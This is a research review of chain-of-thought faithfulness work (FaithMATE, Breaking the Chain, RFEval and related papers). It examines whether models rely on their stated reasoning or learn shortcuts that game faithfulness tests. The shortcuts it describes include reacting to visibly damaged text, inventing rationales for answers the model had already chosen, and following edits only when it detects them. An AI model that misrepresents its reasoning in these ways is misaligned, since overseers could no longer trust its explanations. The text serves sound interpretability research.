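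Sun and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They used five tests as training targets: truncation, Adding Mistake, filler tokens, paraphrase, and the unlearning test, which makes the model forget individual reasoning steps. Using both training methods for every combination of model, dataset and test produced 60 trained models. They used a sixth measure, CC-SHAP, only for evaluation. It checks whether the same words in the question influence both the chain and the answer.

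For truncation, Adding Mistake and filler tokens, the score is the drop in the original answer's probability after the edit. The ideal paraphrase score is zero, and a negative one means that rewording made the original answer less likely. (The printed formula implies the opposite sign, but one of the paper's examples would then need a probability above 1.)

A helper model wrote the edits. For Adding Mistake, its instructions were to replace one word with its opposite "so that the text no longer makes sense". Some of these edits imply a new answer. If "The baker sells 9 of them" becomes "The baker buys 9 of them", a model that follows the chain should answer 33. But the edits are meant to produce nonsense, so a model could also react to how strange the sentence is.

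Training usually raised the score it targeted, in 29 of 30 cases with DPO and 26 of 30 with supervised fine-tuning.

### Transfer among the tests that alter the chain

The table shows how many of the six trained models (three base models, each trained with two methods) improved on each test. The first number is for OpenBookQA and the second is for LogiQA.

| Trained on | Truncation | Adding Mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrase |
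|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Adding Mistake | 3, 5 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Filler tokens | 5, 5 | 4, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Paraphrase | 6, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 6 |

Scores rose in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, excluding cases where the model was trained and evaluated on the same test. If training on one test had no systematic effect on the others, about 36 scores would rise by chance on each dataset.

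Training on other tests most often improved results for truncation and filler tokens, in 28 of 36 cases each. Both edits take information away from the model, so we would expect their results to change together whether the model was following its steps or reacting to their absence. Paraphrase results improved in only 19 of 36 cases, and the datasets differed widely, with improvement in 6 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA and 13 of 18 on LogiQA.

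### Adding Mistake and paraphrase

Training on Adding Mistake lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests may conflict because the paraphrase test rewards invariance, while the other three reward sensitivity. They see invariance as a foundation for sensitivity, but think that training for sensitivity can harm invariance.

The individual results give a more mixed picture. Each cell shows the change after training on Adding Mistake:

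| Model and training | Adding Mistake, OpenBookQA | Paraphrase, OpenBookQA | Adding Mistake, LogiQA | Paraphrase, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | −0.033 | −0.006 | +0.015 | +0.021 |
| Qwen, DPO | +0.029 | −0.010 | +0.184 | +0.009 |
| Gemma, supervised | +0.016 | −0.014 | −0.099 | +0.041 |
| Gemma, DPO | +0.022 | −0.013 | +0.142 | −0.004 |
| Llama, supervised | +0.088 | −0.058 | −0.056 | +0.009 |
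| Llama, DPO | +0.095 | −0.016 | +0.176 | −0.047 |

Training on Adding Mistake failed to raise the Adding Mistake score in three cases, so they provide little evidence about the effect of greater sensitivity. The paraphrase score fell in seven of the other nine, which makes the tension between the two scores look slightly stronger than the overall count does. But the largest gains on Adding Mistake came from DPO on LogiQA, where the paraphrase score hardly changed for two of the three models.

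In the baker's problem, a model that relies more on its steps should move away from 15 when "sells" becomes "buys", and stay with 15 when the helper model rewords the step. A model that reacts to any unfamiliar text should become less sure of 15 in both cases, so a falling paraphrase score is a warning sign. A stable score does not rule out the damage shortcut, because a good paraphrase is fluent and a model that reacts only to text that looks damaged would also pass the test.

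Greater confidence with the intact chain can raise LIFT's scores and also lower the paraphrase score. Suppose the original model gives the answer 15 a probability of 0.80 with its own chain, 0.60 after a planted mistake and 0.78 after rewording. Its scores are 0.20 for Adding Mistake and −0.02 for paraphrase. If training raises only the probability with the intact chain, to 0.90, the scores become 0.30 and −0.12. Opposite movements on the two tests can therefore have a mundane cause, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because greater confidence would probably carry over to reworded chains at least in part.

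Bad paraphrases could have produced the same result. Resck and colleagues concluded that their own paraphrases had altered the content of the reasoning. Sun and colleagues therefore inspected ten reasoning chains from Gemma on OpenBookQA whose paraphrase scores had fallen after training on Adding Mistake, and found that the rewording generally preserved the meaning. This is a small sample from one model. In the example they print, the score fell only from +0.0002 to −0.0010, so it is little evidence of what happens when rewording has a large effect.

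The 95% confidence intervals cover only Llama on OpenBookQA and Gemma on LogiQA. After training on Adding Mistake, Llama's paraphrase score clearly fell with both training methods. Gemma's clearly rose with supervised fine-tuning, and its small fall with DPO was not distinguishable from zero. Across all five training targets, all six of Llama's statistically clear declines were on the paraphrase test, compared with only one of Gemma's nine.

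### The opposite trade-off in text classifiers

In an earlier experiment, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022, *Balanced Adversarial Training*) found a tension in the other direction. They trained text classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with randomly substituted synonyms, which should leave the label unchanged. They then searched for synonym substitutions that wrongly changed the classifier's label, and for single antonym substitutions that should have changed it but did not.

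Training for invariance made the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa less sensitive to changes in meaning. The success rate of the synonym search fell from 36% to 11% for BERT and from 31% to 10% for RoBERTa, but the success rate of the antonym search rose from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. This is evidence against treating invariance as a general foundation for sensitivity, although both classifiers are much simpler than models that produce a chain of thought.

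Chen and colleagues avoided the trade-off by training BERT to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the success rate of the synonym search from 37% to 26% and that of the antonym search from 57% to 34%, with no loss of accuracy. The comparable step for chains of thought would be to reward sensitivity to mistakes and stability under rewording in the same training run. Sun and colleagues mention combining several tests in one reward as possible future work.

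### Merging two trained models

They did try to combine tests after training. FaithMATE stores what each model has learned as an adapter, a set of changes to the original weights. Adding two adapters together gives a merged model without further training. These are the results for Llama on OpenBookQA with DPO:

| Model | Truncation | Adding Mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrase (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
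| Original | 0.1208 | 0.0966 | 0.1549 | −0.0222 |
| Trained on truncation | 0.1478 | 0.1222 | 0.1538 | −0.0043 |
| Trained on filler tokens | 0.1674 | 0.1384 | 0.1786 | −0.0107 |
| Both merged | 0.3764 | 0.2264 | 0.3799 | −0.0397 |

(Another table in the paper gives the original paraphrase score as −0.0144, but the changes it lists for the DPO models match −0.0222.)

Merging the two adapters raised the truncation score by 0.256, more than three times their separate gains combined. Sun and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the objectives. Each adapter alone had brought the paraphrase score closer to zero, but merging them pushed it further from zero than in the original model. The same happened in all 18 merged models across the three base models, including the nine that contained an adapter trained on paraphrase. Sun and colleagues suspect that paraphrase training changes the weights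 in a direction that partly conflicts with the other objectives.

In the merged model, truncating the reasoning lowers the original answer's probability by about 38 percentage points on average, while rewording it changes that probability by about 4, so the model does not react equally to every alteration. We would expect this difference from a model that follows its stated steps, but also from one that reacts to visible damage, since missing sentences and rows of dots are easy to recognize.

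The gain was smaller on Adding Mistake, the only one of the three sensitivity tests that leaves the model a complete chain of reasoning. This is consistent with the model reacting to visible damage, but the gain could also be smaller because one wrong word removes less information than a missing passage does.

### Gains on tests that leave the chain intact

The best evidence that training did more than teach models to react to altered text comes from the unlearning test. This test changes the model's weights and leaves the chain intact, so a habit of switching answers after damaged text would not directly raise the score. Training on one of the four tests that alter the chain still raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens produced about 83% of the average gain from training on the unlearning test.

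These gains are small, however. The unlearning score is the share of reasoning steps whose removal from the model's memory changes the answer. Its average gain was between 0.008 and 0.040, depending on the training target and dataset, or roughly one to four more steps in every hundred. Results also varied by model. Seven of the eight changes for Llama on OpenBookQA were statistically clear gains, while five of the eight for Gemma on LogiQA were statistically clear declines. Even a real gain may not reflect greater reliance on the stated reasoning, because a generally more fragile model might also change its answer more often when its weights change.

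In the opposite direction, training on the unlearning test improved the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues report 23 of 25 on LogiQA, but they left out Llama with supervised fine-tuning because it did exceptionally badly. With it included, the count is 24 of 30. They conclude that the unlearning test is the more reliable training target.

Yet training on the unlearning test also lowered the paraphrase score in four of six cases on OpenBookQA. The average decline was 0.019, about the same as after training on Adding Mistake. The unlearning test does not edit chains, so selecting chains for sensitivity to edited text cannot be the only reason a model becomes less stable under rewording.

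CC-SHAP scores improved in 42 of 48 cases after training on the tests that alter the chain. Learning only to abandon an answer when text looks damaged would not obviously improve these scores either. But the average gains ranged only from 0.004 to 0.033 on a scale from −1 to 1. Several models had little room to improve because their original scores were above 0.9.

The accuracy results are also evidence against general fragility. Accuracy rose in all 30 models trained on OpenBookQA, by an average of 7.8 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 with DPO. On LogiQA, it barely changed on average and rose in 17 of 30 cases. These results are not evidence against the models having learned to detect damaged text precisely, since that would not lower their accuracy.

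### What the higher-scoring chains look like

Because the model trains on its own unaltered chains, a higher score may come from a change in how it writes them. Sun and colleagues examined the 20 largest improvements in Qwen's chains after DPO for each of the four tests that alter the chain. These improvements came from 27 of the 100 OpenBookQA questions.

On 15 of these questions, the chain improved greatly on more than one test, often because it agreed better with the answer. A chain can agree with its answer even when the reasoning is bad. On a question about which wheel would stop a car quickest, the original chain correctly states that dry brake pads give the most friction, but then picks the wheel with *wet* pads. After training, the model still picks the wet pads, but explains that water increases friction by acting as "a bonding agent". The truncation score rises from 0.19 to 0.92.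 The chain now supports the answer, but the model may have made up a reason for an answer it was already likely to give.

Eight more questions improved greatly only on Adding Mistake. Their original chains were repetitive, and training shortened them from an average of 899 characters to 730 without changing the answers, all of which were correct. Repetition can protect an answer because the model can still use a correct statement elsewhere in the chain when one word is wrong. Removing repetition would make the answer depend more on each remaining word, and could also make it more vulnerable to small shifts in meaning when someone rewords the chain. This might explain part of the tension with paraphrase, although Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

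In one of the eight, the question asks what plant growth may cause and states that growing plants may have more leaves. The Adding Mistake score rises from 0.01 to 0.99, so changing one word now removes nearly all the probability from the correct option, "an uptick in the number of leaves". The new chain ends with "the correct answer is A". If the edit changed "correct" to "incorrect", a model that follows the text would have good reason to change its answer. If it changed a word in the discussion of another option, the model should still have chosen A because of the fact given in the question. The paper does not show the edited chain, so either edit is possible.

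Scores for two questions improved greatly only on the truncation test. In both, the original chain revealed the answer early, while the new one went through the options first. Sun and colleagues interpret this as less post hoc rationalization. The same change would appear if the model had learned to withhold decisive information until the end, as in the vague version of the baker's chain.

Sun and colleagues had the original and trained models each read their own reasoning chains, so a difference in scores could come from a change in writing, a change in reading, or both. Having each model answer from the other's chains would help to separate these effects.

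### How far gains spread in other training methods

Gains from training on other measures of faithfulness have also transferred only partly. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used DPO to train models to write explanations that depend on the same words in the question as their answers do. They studied explanations written after the answer and estimated each word's importance with methods such as LIME. The gains carried over to new datasets, where agreement between the word rankings for answers and explanations rose by about 10% to 14%, but mostly not to other methods of estimating importance.

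Admoni and colleagues argue that their models were not exploiting quirks of the method, because a second score, not used in training, also improved. But both scores compare the same importance estimates, so a quirk in those estimates could raise both. The argument has a similar weakness when applied to FaithMATE. If training on truncation also improves results on filler tokens, that is weak evidence against a shortcut, because both tests give the model an obviously incomplete chain. Improvement on unlearning is better evidence, since that test has less in common with truncation.

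Larger models do not necessarily generalize across tests either. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with up to 235 billion parameters to write chains of thought from which another model could predict their answers to a changed question. One version of the training changed the question by removing a cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the other changed it into a related question. Training on cue removal also worked for cues the model had not seen, but Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two versions.

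The effect of training also depended on whether the cue was for or against an option. One score measured how well the other model recognized when a cue had influenced the answer, with a penalty for false alarms. In Qwen3-235B, training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

### Limits of the FaithMATE results

Most of the changes in FaithMATE are small. Averaged over all six measures, supervised fine-tuning raised scores by 0.013 and DPO by 0.020. After training on Adding Mistake, the paraphrase score fell by an average of 0.019 on OpenBookQA, about as large as the effect rewording had on the original models. On LogiQA, it rose by an average of 0.005. Counting how many scores rose gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one. The confidence intervals capture variation between test questions but not between training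 runs, which might also change the results.

Multiple-choice questions make the tests easy to run, but a model can often answer them without its chain of thought, and preferences for certain answer letters can affect the scores. OpenBookQA also supplies a relevant fact with each question. Sun and colleagues suggest that models can bypass corrupted steps on this dataset because it depends on recalling facts, which might explain why training on Adding Mistake transferred so poorly there. Results could differ on longer problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its steps.

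Results from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters may also not apply to larger models, which can more often answer without a chain and may be better at recognizing edits. FaithMATE's training was relatively mild. It selects from chains that the original model has already written, and Qwen's chains on LogiQA stayed about the same length, averaging 284 tokens before training and between 271 and 324 afterward. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Yu, Chen and colleagues, truncation rewards shortened the chains drastically. A model that keeps writing new chains in response to the reward has more opportunity to find a shortcut, so stronger training may have larger side effects than the modest ones seen in FaithMATE.

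## Edits that imply a particular new answer

Counting how often answers change ignores what they change to. In a directed edit, the experimenter changes a step so that it implies a particular new answer, and the model gets credit only for giving that answer. In the baker's problem, the right answer is 19 if the edited step has four trays making 28 rolls, and 13 if it has them making 22.

This makes the damage shortcut far less useful. A model that can multiply can detect the error in either edit equally well, but detecting it does not help the model choose between 19 and 13. To get both answers right, the model has to use the number in the step.

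### Estimating reliance from the follow rate

Call the share of questions on which the model gives the implied answer the follow rate, $f$. Some of these answers will be lucky. In the toy model introduced earlier, a model follows its steps on a share $r$ of the questions, and on the rest it switches at random with probability $d$. With $k$ options, a random switch lands on the implied answer once in every $k - 1$ times, so

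$$c = r + (1 - r)\,d, \qquad f = r + \frac{(1 - r)\,d}{k - 1},$$

where $c$ is the share of changed answers. The difference $c - f$ is the share of answers that changed to something other than the implied answer. Random switching spreads these evenly over $k - 2$ options and should send the same number to the implied one. Subtracting those lucky hits gives

$$r = f - \frac{c - f}{k - 2}.$$

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions, changes 144 answers ($c = 0.72$), and gives the implied answer 88 times ($f = 0.44$). The other 56 changes go to the two remaining options, an average of 28 each, so about 28 of the 88 matches are probably chance. That leaves about 60 answers that reflect reliance, fewer than half of the 144 changes. The estimate is therefore $r = 0.30$, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 either way.

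The same calculation separates the four invented models that all scored 0.80 on changed answers:

| Reliance ($r$) | Chance of switching on the rest ($d$) | Changed answers ($c$) | Follow rate ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The method fails if there are only two options, because every changed answer is the implied one. This makes $f$ equal to $c$, and the formula divides by zero. If the answer can be any number, a random switch almost never produces the implied answer, so $f$ by itself is a good estimate of $r$.

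The formula also assumes that a model that isn't following its steps switches to each of the other options equally often. If the implied answer was already the model's second choice, it might get half of these switches instead of a third, and the same counts of 144 and 88 would then give $r = 0.16$. A control edit, which looks as unusual as the test edit but has no bearing on the answer, can show how often the model switches to each option when the text is merely unusual.

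### Tasks with a fixed rule

To make a directed edit, the experimenter must know what answer the edited reasoning implies. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ensured this by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate work into a decision. They studied schema-guided reasoning, where a model fills in an explicit structure, such as a checklist, before it decides. Developers like this format because a person can correct the structure and expect the decision to change accordingly. For example, a teacher might change one line of a grading rubric and expect a new grade.

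| Task | Structure the model writes | Edit | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | Rubric of 6 to 8 true-or-false items | Flip items | A numerical grade |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions | Flip answers | Supported or refuted |
| TabFact (checking claims against tables) | A formal query | Change a column or operator | True or false |
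| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | The value of each variable, line by line | Change a value | Any Python value |

The model first writes its structure and decision. If the structure is correct, the researchers introduce an error (a counterfactual edit), and if it is wrong, they replace it with the right one (a correction). They then insert the new structure into the model's side of the conversation, followed by a cue such as "Final grade:", so the model only has to fill in the decision. The original question stays in the conversation.

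Write $C$ for the rule and $N$ for the number of examples. On example $i$, the model originally writes the structure $s_i$ and the decision $y_i$. After the researchers replace the structure with $s'_i$, it gives the decision $y'_i$. With $\#$ standing for "the number of", the two main scores are

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i = C(s_i)\}}{N},$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i = C(s_i) \text{ and } y'_i = C(s'_i)\}}{N}.$$

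$F_{\text{ID}}$ is the share of examples on which the model's decision agrees with its own structure. A high $F_{\text{ID}}$ alone is not evidence that the model relies on the structure, because the model could reach its decision from the question and then write a structure to match. $F_{\text{Strong}}$ also requires the decision after the edit to match what the new structure implies. $F_{\text{OOD}}$ depends only on the decision after the edit.

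In one RiceChem example, a student explains why removing a fifth electron from silicon takes much more energy than removing the third or fourth. The rubric has eight items, and the grade is the number marked true. Qwen-3 8B marks seven as true and gives a grade of 7, so the example counts toward $F_{\text{ID}}$. The researchers then change one item, on whether the student correctly relates potential energy to ionization energy, from true to false, which lowers the implied grade to 6. The model gives a 6, although the student's answer has not changed, so the example also counts toward $F_{\text{Strong}}$.

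Another example shows why $F_{\text{OOD}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ can differ. Qwen-3 8B marks four items as true for a weaker answer but gives it a 6. After the researchers correct the rubric, leaving two items true, the model gives a 2. Somov and colleagues present this as a successful correction. It counts toward $F_{\text{OOD}}$ but can't count toward $F_{\text{Strong}}$, because the original grade didn't match the original rubric.

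### How often models followed the edit

They tested twelve open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters, with the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models turned off. These are averages over all twelve, calculated from their results:

| Task | $F_{\text{ID}}$ | $F_{\text{OOD}}$ | $F_{\text{Strong}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
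| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

(For AVeriTeC, Somov and colleagues give averages of about 0.72 and 0.49 for $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$, which match their individual results only if Qwen3-235B is left out.)

They conclude that models treat the structures as influential context, but not as a stable basis for the decision. The evidence for this is weaker on AVeriTeC and TabFact than on other tasks because they have only two possible decisions. A model that chose at random after every edit would get an $F_{\text{OOD}}$ of about 0.5, and one that always changed its answer after a decision-changing edit could score close to 1. Averages of 0.55 and 0.48 are therefore weak evidence of whether models read the edited structure. Some low scores may also come from unusable output. Under the most forceful instructions, Qwen3-235B had an accuracy of 0.00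 on AVeriTeC, which is hard to explain otherwise with only two verdicts.

RiceChem is more informative, because a random grade would seldom match the edited rubric. Qwen-3 32B gave the implied grade 86% of the time, and Llama-3.2 3B did so 21% of the time. Larger models generally did better, perhaps because they are better at adding up the rubric.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap on CRUXEval. Its decisions agreed with its own traces on 74% of programs, but its $F_{\text{Strong}}$ was only 0.16. The model can still see the program after the edit, and a capable model can work out the output from the code. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result, and the edit changes the intermediate value from 4 to 7. A model that follows the trace should answer 14, but the program returns 8. Answering 8 is a reasonable way to resolve the conflict,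 but it means that the trace did not determine the answer and that editing it did not steer the model.

A high $F_{\text{ID}}$ is therefore weak evidence that a capable model relies on its stated reasoning. If the model can solve the problem directly and can also write a correct trace, its answer will match the trace even if neither depends on the other.

### Disrupting and correcting

Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. Somov and colleagues conclude that it is easier to disrupt a good answer with a wrong structure than to repair a bad answer with a correct one.

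The comparison has a weakness because the two kinds of edit apply to different examples. Corrections occur only where the model got the structure wrong, and those examples are probably harder. A model that misreads a student's answer may also be worse at applying the rubric.

We would also expect this asymmetry from a model that reacts to damage. A counterfactual edit contradicts the question, so it may look wrong, while a correction makes the structure fit the question better. On TabFact, a model that dropped its answer whenever the query looked wrong would get credit for following counterfactual edits but not corrections. Random switching is a less likely explanation on RiceChem, which has a wider range of grades, although a model that had become less confident in a grade of 7 might well choose a 6.

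### Handing the calculation to a tool

A model can also fail to give the implied answer because it cannot apply the rule. For example, it might accept the edited rubric and then miscount the items. To find out how much this mattered, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applies the rule exactly. The model sends its structure to the tool, for example as a list of true and false values, and the tool's output counts as the decision. After an edit, the model passes the test if what it sends to the tool implies the same decision as the edited structure.

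For most combinations of model and task, this reduced the gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ to less than 0.03. The main exceptions were on RiceChem, where small models had trouble writing a correct tool call. The remaining gap was 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper gives two starting gaps for some models, such as 0.41 and 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC.

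Somov and colleagues infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. They draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result on CRUXEval, where the large Qwen models rarely followed edited traces on their own but passed them to the tool correctly. The researchers take this as proof that these models had been bypassing the trace rather than failing to calculate.

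Both explanations fit because, with the tool, the model only has to copy the structure into a tool call. It doesn't have to calculate the decision, and it has no chance to decide from the question. A cleaner test would show the model the edited structure without the question. If it then gave the implied answer, that would show it could apply the rule, and a failure with the question present would mean it had preferred the question. For CRUXEval, bypassing is already the better explanation, since the models that are best at predicting program outputs had some of the largest gaps.

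The tool is still a practical solution for a developer who wants people to control decisions by editing a checklist, because it forces the decision to depend on the checklist. But with the tool, average accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, though it hardly changed on RiceChem. Malformed tool calls may explain some of the decline, but the decline also suggests that models had often reached correct answers that their own structures did not support.

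### Training models to give the implied answer

Telling models to follow the structure had mixed effects. One set of instructions told them that someone might have altered the structure and that it took priority over the original context. A stronger version called the structure the ultimate truth. On RiceChem, the stronger version raised the $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.63, but on AVeriTeC it lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.21. With the same stronger instructions, Qwen-3 32B improved from 0.50 to 0.76 on AVeriTeC.

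Somov and colleagues then trained two models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which FaithMATE also used. Each training example contained an edited structure and two responses. The preferred response gave the decision implied by the edit, and the rejected one kept the original decision. LIFT, by contrast, selects examples by how far the original answer's probability falls, regardless of which answer replaces it.

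The table below shows the results for Qwen-3 8B. The last two columns give the share of self-consistent decisions that also followed the edit, calculated from the other columns as $F_{\text{Strong}}$ divided by $F_{\text{ID}}$.

| Task | $F_{\text{ID}}$ before | $F_{\text{ID}}$ after | $F_{\text{Strong}}$ before | $F_{\text{Strong}}$ after | Followed the edit if consistent, before (%) | After (%) |
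|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 83 | 85 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 43 | 31 |
| TabFact | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 68 | 79 |
| CRUXEval | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 55 | 62 |

The largest gain is on RiceChem, from 0.52 to 0.73, and Somov and colleagues cite it as evidence that preference training works much better than instructions. But nearly all of it comes from better agreement between the model's decisions and its *unedited* rubrics. Among examples where the two agreed, the model followed the edit about as often as before. The training may mainly have taught the model to count rubric items correctly, which would improve its use of the rubric without making it more responsive to edits.

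On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but the model did not follow edits any more often. It became better at reaching the right verdict and at writing a checklist that matched it, apparently without coming to depend on the checklist. Before training, models already judged 82% of the claims correctly on average without writing a checklist, so they had little need for one.

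Gains in following edits were modest on TabFact and CRUXEval. Llama-3.1 8B also improved on CRUXEval, from 0.22 to 0.34, but its results there varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.14). Its $F_{\text{Strong}}$ rose by 0.03 or less on the other tasks.

This training leaves less room for the damage shortcut but does not rule it out. DPO compares the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall because the model abandons its original answer, even if the implied answer becomes no more likely. With only two possible verdicts, abandoning one means giving the other, but with many possible answers, a model that only learned to abandon its answer would lower the training loss without raising $F_{\text{Strong}}$. Scoring the implied answer is therefore useful even when the training objective is less strict.

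### Directed edits in free-form reasoning

Most chains of thought contain no rubric or formal query that determines which answer an edit implies. Arithmetic is the easiest case to check without one, because anyone can recalculate the answer from an edited number. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and to find the most valuable path through a grid of numbers, writing out every intermediate result in both tasks. They then replaced one result with a random number and counted a success only if the output matched a simulation of the edited calculation. For example, when they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the edit implied.

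The model often followed such edits, though less often in multiplication than in the grid problems. In multiplication, it most often failed because it took a shortcut when multiplying by 1, ignoring the edited digit and copying the other number. So a model can rely on some of its written steps and bypass the easy ones in the same chain, and a test that edits only one kind of step would not detect this.

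Multiple-choice questions allow another kind of directed edit. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a step that restates the options with their letters shifted, so that option A becomes B, B becomes C, and so on. A model that had favored A should now choose B. For comparison, they also tried adding a mistake to the option the model had chosen, and accepted a switch to any other option as the expected change. A model could also pass either test by openly correcting the inserted step and keeping its original answer.

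When the inserted step read as ordinary forward reasoning, all six models scored lower on the directed edit than on the undirected one, both on difficult science questions and on questions about global facts. On the science questions, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 29% on the directed edit and 54% on the undirected one, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 46% and 55%. We would expect this if undirected scoring gives credit for changes that do not follow from the edit. But the edits also differ in difficulty, since relabeled options are easy to lose track of. When Xiong and colleagues phrased the inserted step as a reconsideration, five of the six models scored higher on the directed edit on the factual questions.

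Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, extended the idea to 7,186 problems in areas such as math, code, law and paper review. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a specific wrong answer. The researchers placed this text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Another model then identified which answer, or stance, each part of the output supported.

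Write $r$ and $a$ for the original reasoning and answer, $r_{\text{new}}$ and $a'$ for the reasoning and answer after the insertion, and $S$ for the stance of a passage. (Here $r$ is a text, not the share in the toy model.) The insertion has causal influence if

$$\kappa = \mathbf{1}\big[S(r_{\text{new}}) \neq S(r) \;\vee\; S(a') \neq S(a)\big]$$

equals 1. This counts any change, like an ordinary perturbation test. The direction comes from a separate requirement, stance consistency. Each part of the output must support the same answer as the part before it, including the inserted reasoning, or must explicitly identify what was wrong there. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it has causal influence and both its original and new outputs are consistent.

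If the inserted reasoning leads to 19 rolls, a model that continues to 19 passes. A model that returns to 15 without explanation fails. One that jumps to 33 without explanation also fails, but only if the test counts 19 and 33 as different stances. Often it doesn't, because math problems without answer options have only three stances, "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know", so 19 and 33 both count as "incorrect". Code, logic and paper review also have just two main stances. On such problems, the test again cannot distinguish following the reasoning from abandoning the original answer.

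A model also fails under this formula if it immediately points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer ends in a new stance. The older corruption tests have the same drawback.

Twelve open reasoning models passed the test on 50% of the problems that met its conditions, with pass rates from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Scores were lowest in code (24%) and math (28%), where models often corrected the error without mentioning it, and highest in law (70%). The math and code results are less certain because human reviewers accepted only 75% of the sampled flawed reasoning in math and 65% in code, compared with 90% overall.

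Training also affected these scores. In two model families, versions with only supervised fine-tuning scored 60% and 61%, while versions that also had reinforcement learning scored 46% and 51%. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards focused on format and correct final answers and did not encourage consistency between the reasoning and the answer. A reward for correct answers also favors reaching the right answer despite false reasoning, whether or not the model explains the correction.

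When the implied answer is unclear, experimenters can still check whether the model uses the edited material. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* looked for words that appeared only in the altered step and found more of them in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ignored the alteration. This supports the idea that the errors came from the edit, but a model can repeat a word without reasoning from it. An answer scored as wrong after an edit is also not enough to show that the model followed the edit. In a small sample from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, human annotators judged that in 40% of the supposedly propagated errors, the model had ignored the altered step and the automatic scoring had misread its answer.

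The paper also found that how often a model follows an error depends on the choice of problems. Gemma-2 9B carried the error through to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on grade-school math and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard. When a model can easily solve a problem again, a low follow rate may only mean that it detected the conflict and used its own calculation instead.

### Copied answers and obedient models

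A model can give the implied answer without reasoning from the steps if the edit states that answer outright. Xiong and colleagues added a final sentence to a finished chain, announcing that a different option was correct. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to answer the science questions immediately, it gave the announced option 77% of the time. When the new ending argued for the option instead, the model followed only 39% of the time. It seems to have copied the conclusion more readily than it followed an argument. The 32-billion-parameter model did the opposite, following the announcement 40% of the time and the argument 63% of the time. *Process or Result?* (2025) similarly reports that altered results at the end of a long chain can lead reasoning models to ignore correct steps.

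A better edit implies the new answer without stating it, so the model still has to work it out. For example, "Four trays of 6 make 28 rolls" leaves the model to subtract 9 and get 19, whereas "That leaves 24 − 9 = 19" gives the answer directly. Some edits should also raise the answer and others lower it. If every edited rubric lowered the grade by one point, a model could learn during training to subtract one from its original grade whenever it noticed an edit, without reading the rubric.

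Even a well-designed directed edit measures only how a model treats edited reasoning. A model trained on such edits could learn to follow a structure when it detects that someone has changed it, but still base its decision on the question when the structure is its own. $F_{\text{ID}}$ would be high because the model would write a rubric that matches its decision, and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ would be high because it would follow the edited rubric. The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built also behaved differently on ordinary and edited text, but this model would also need to work out what the edit implies. Nobody has shown that a language model learns this, but directed edits cannot rule it out, and obvious edits would make it easier to learn.

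## Control edits and kinds of edit not used in training

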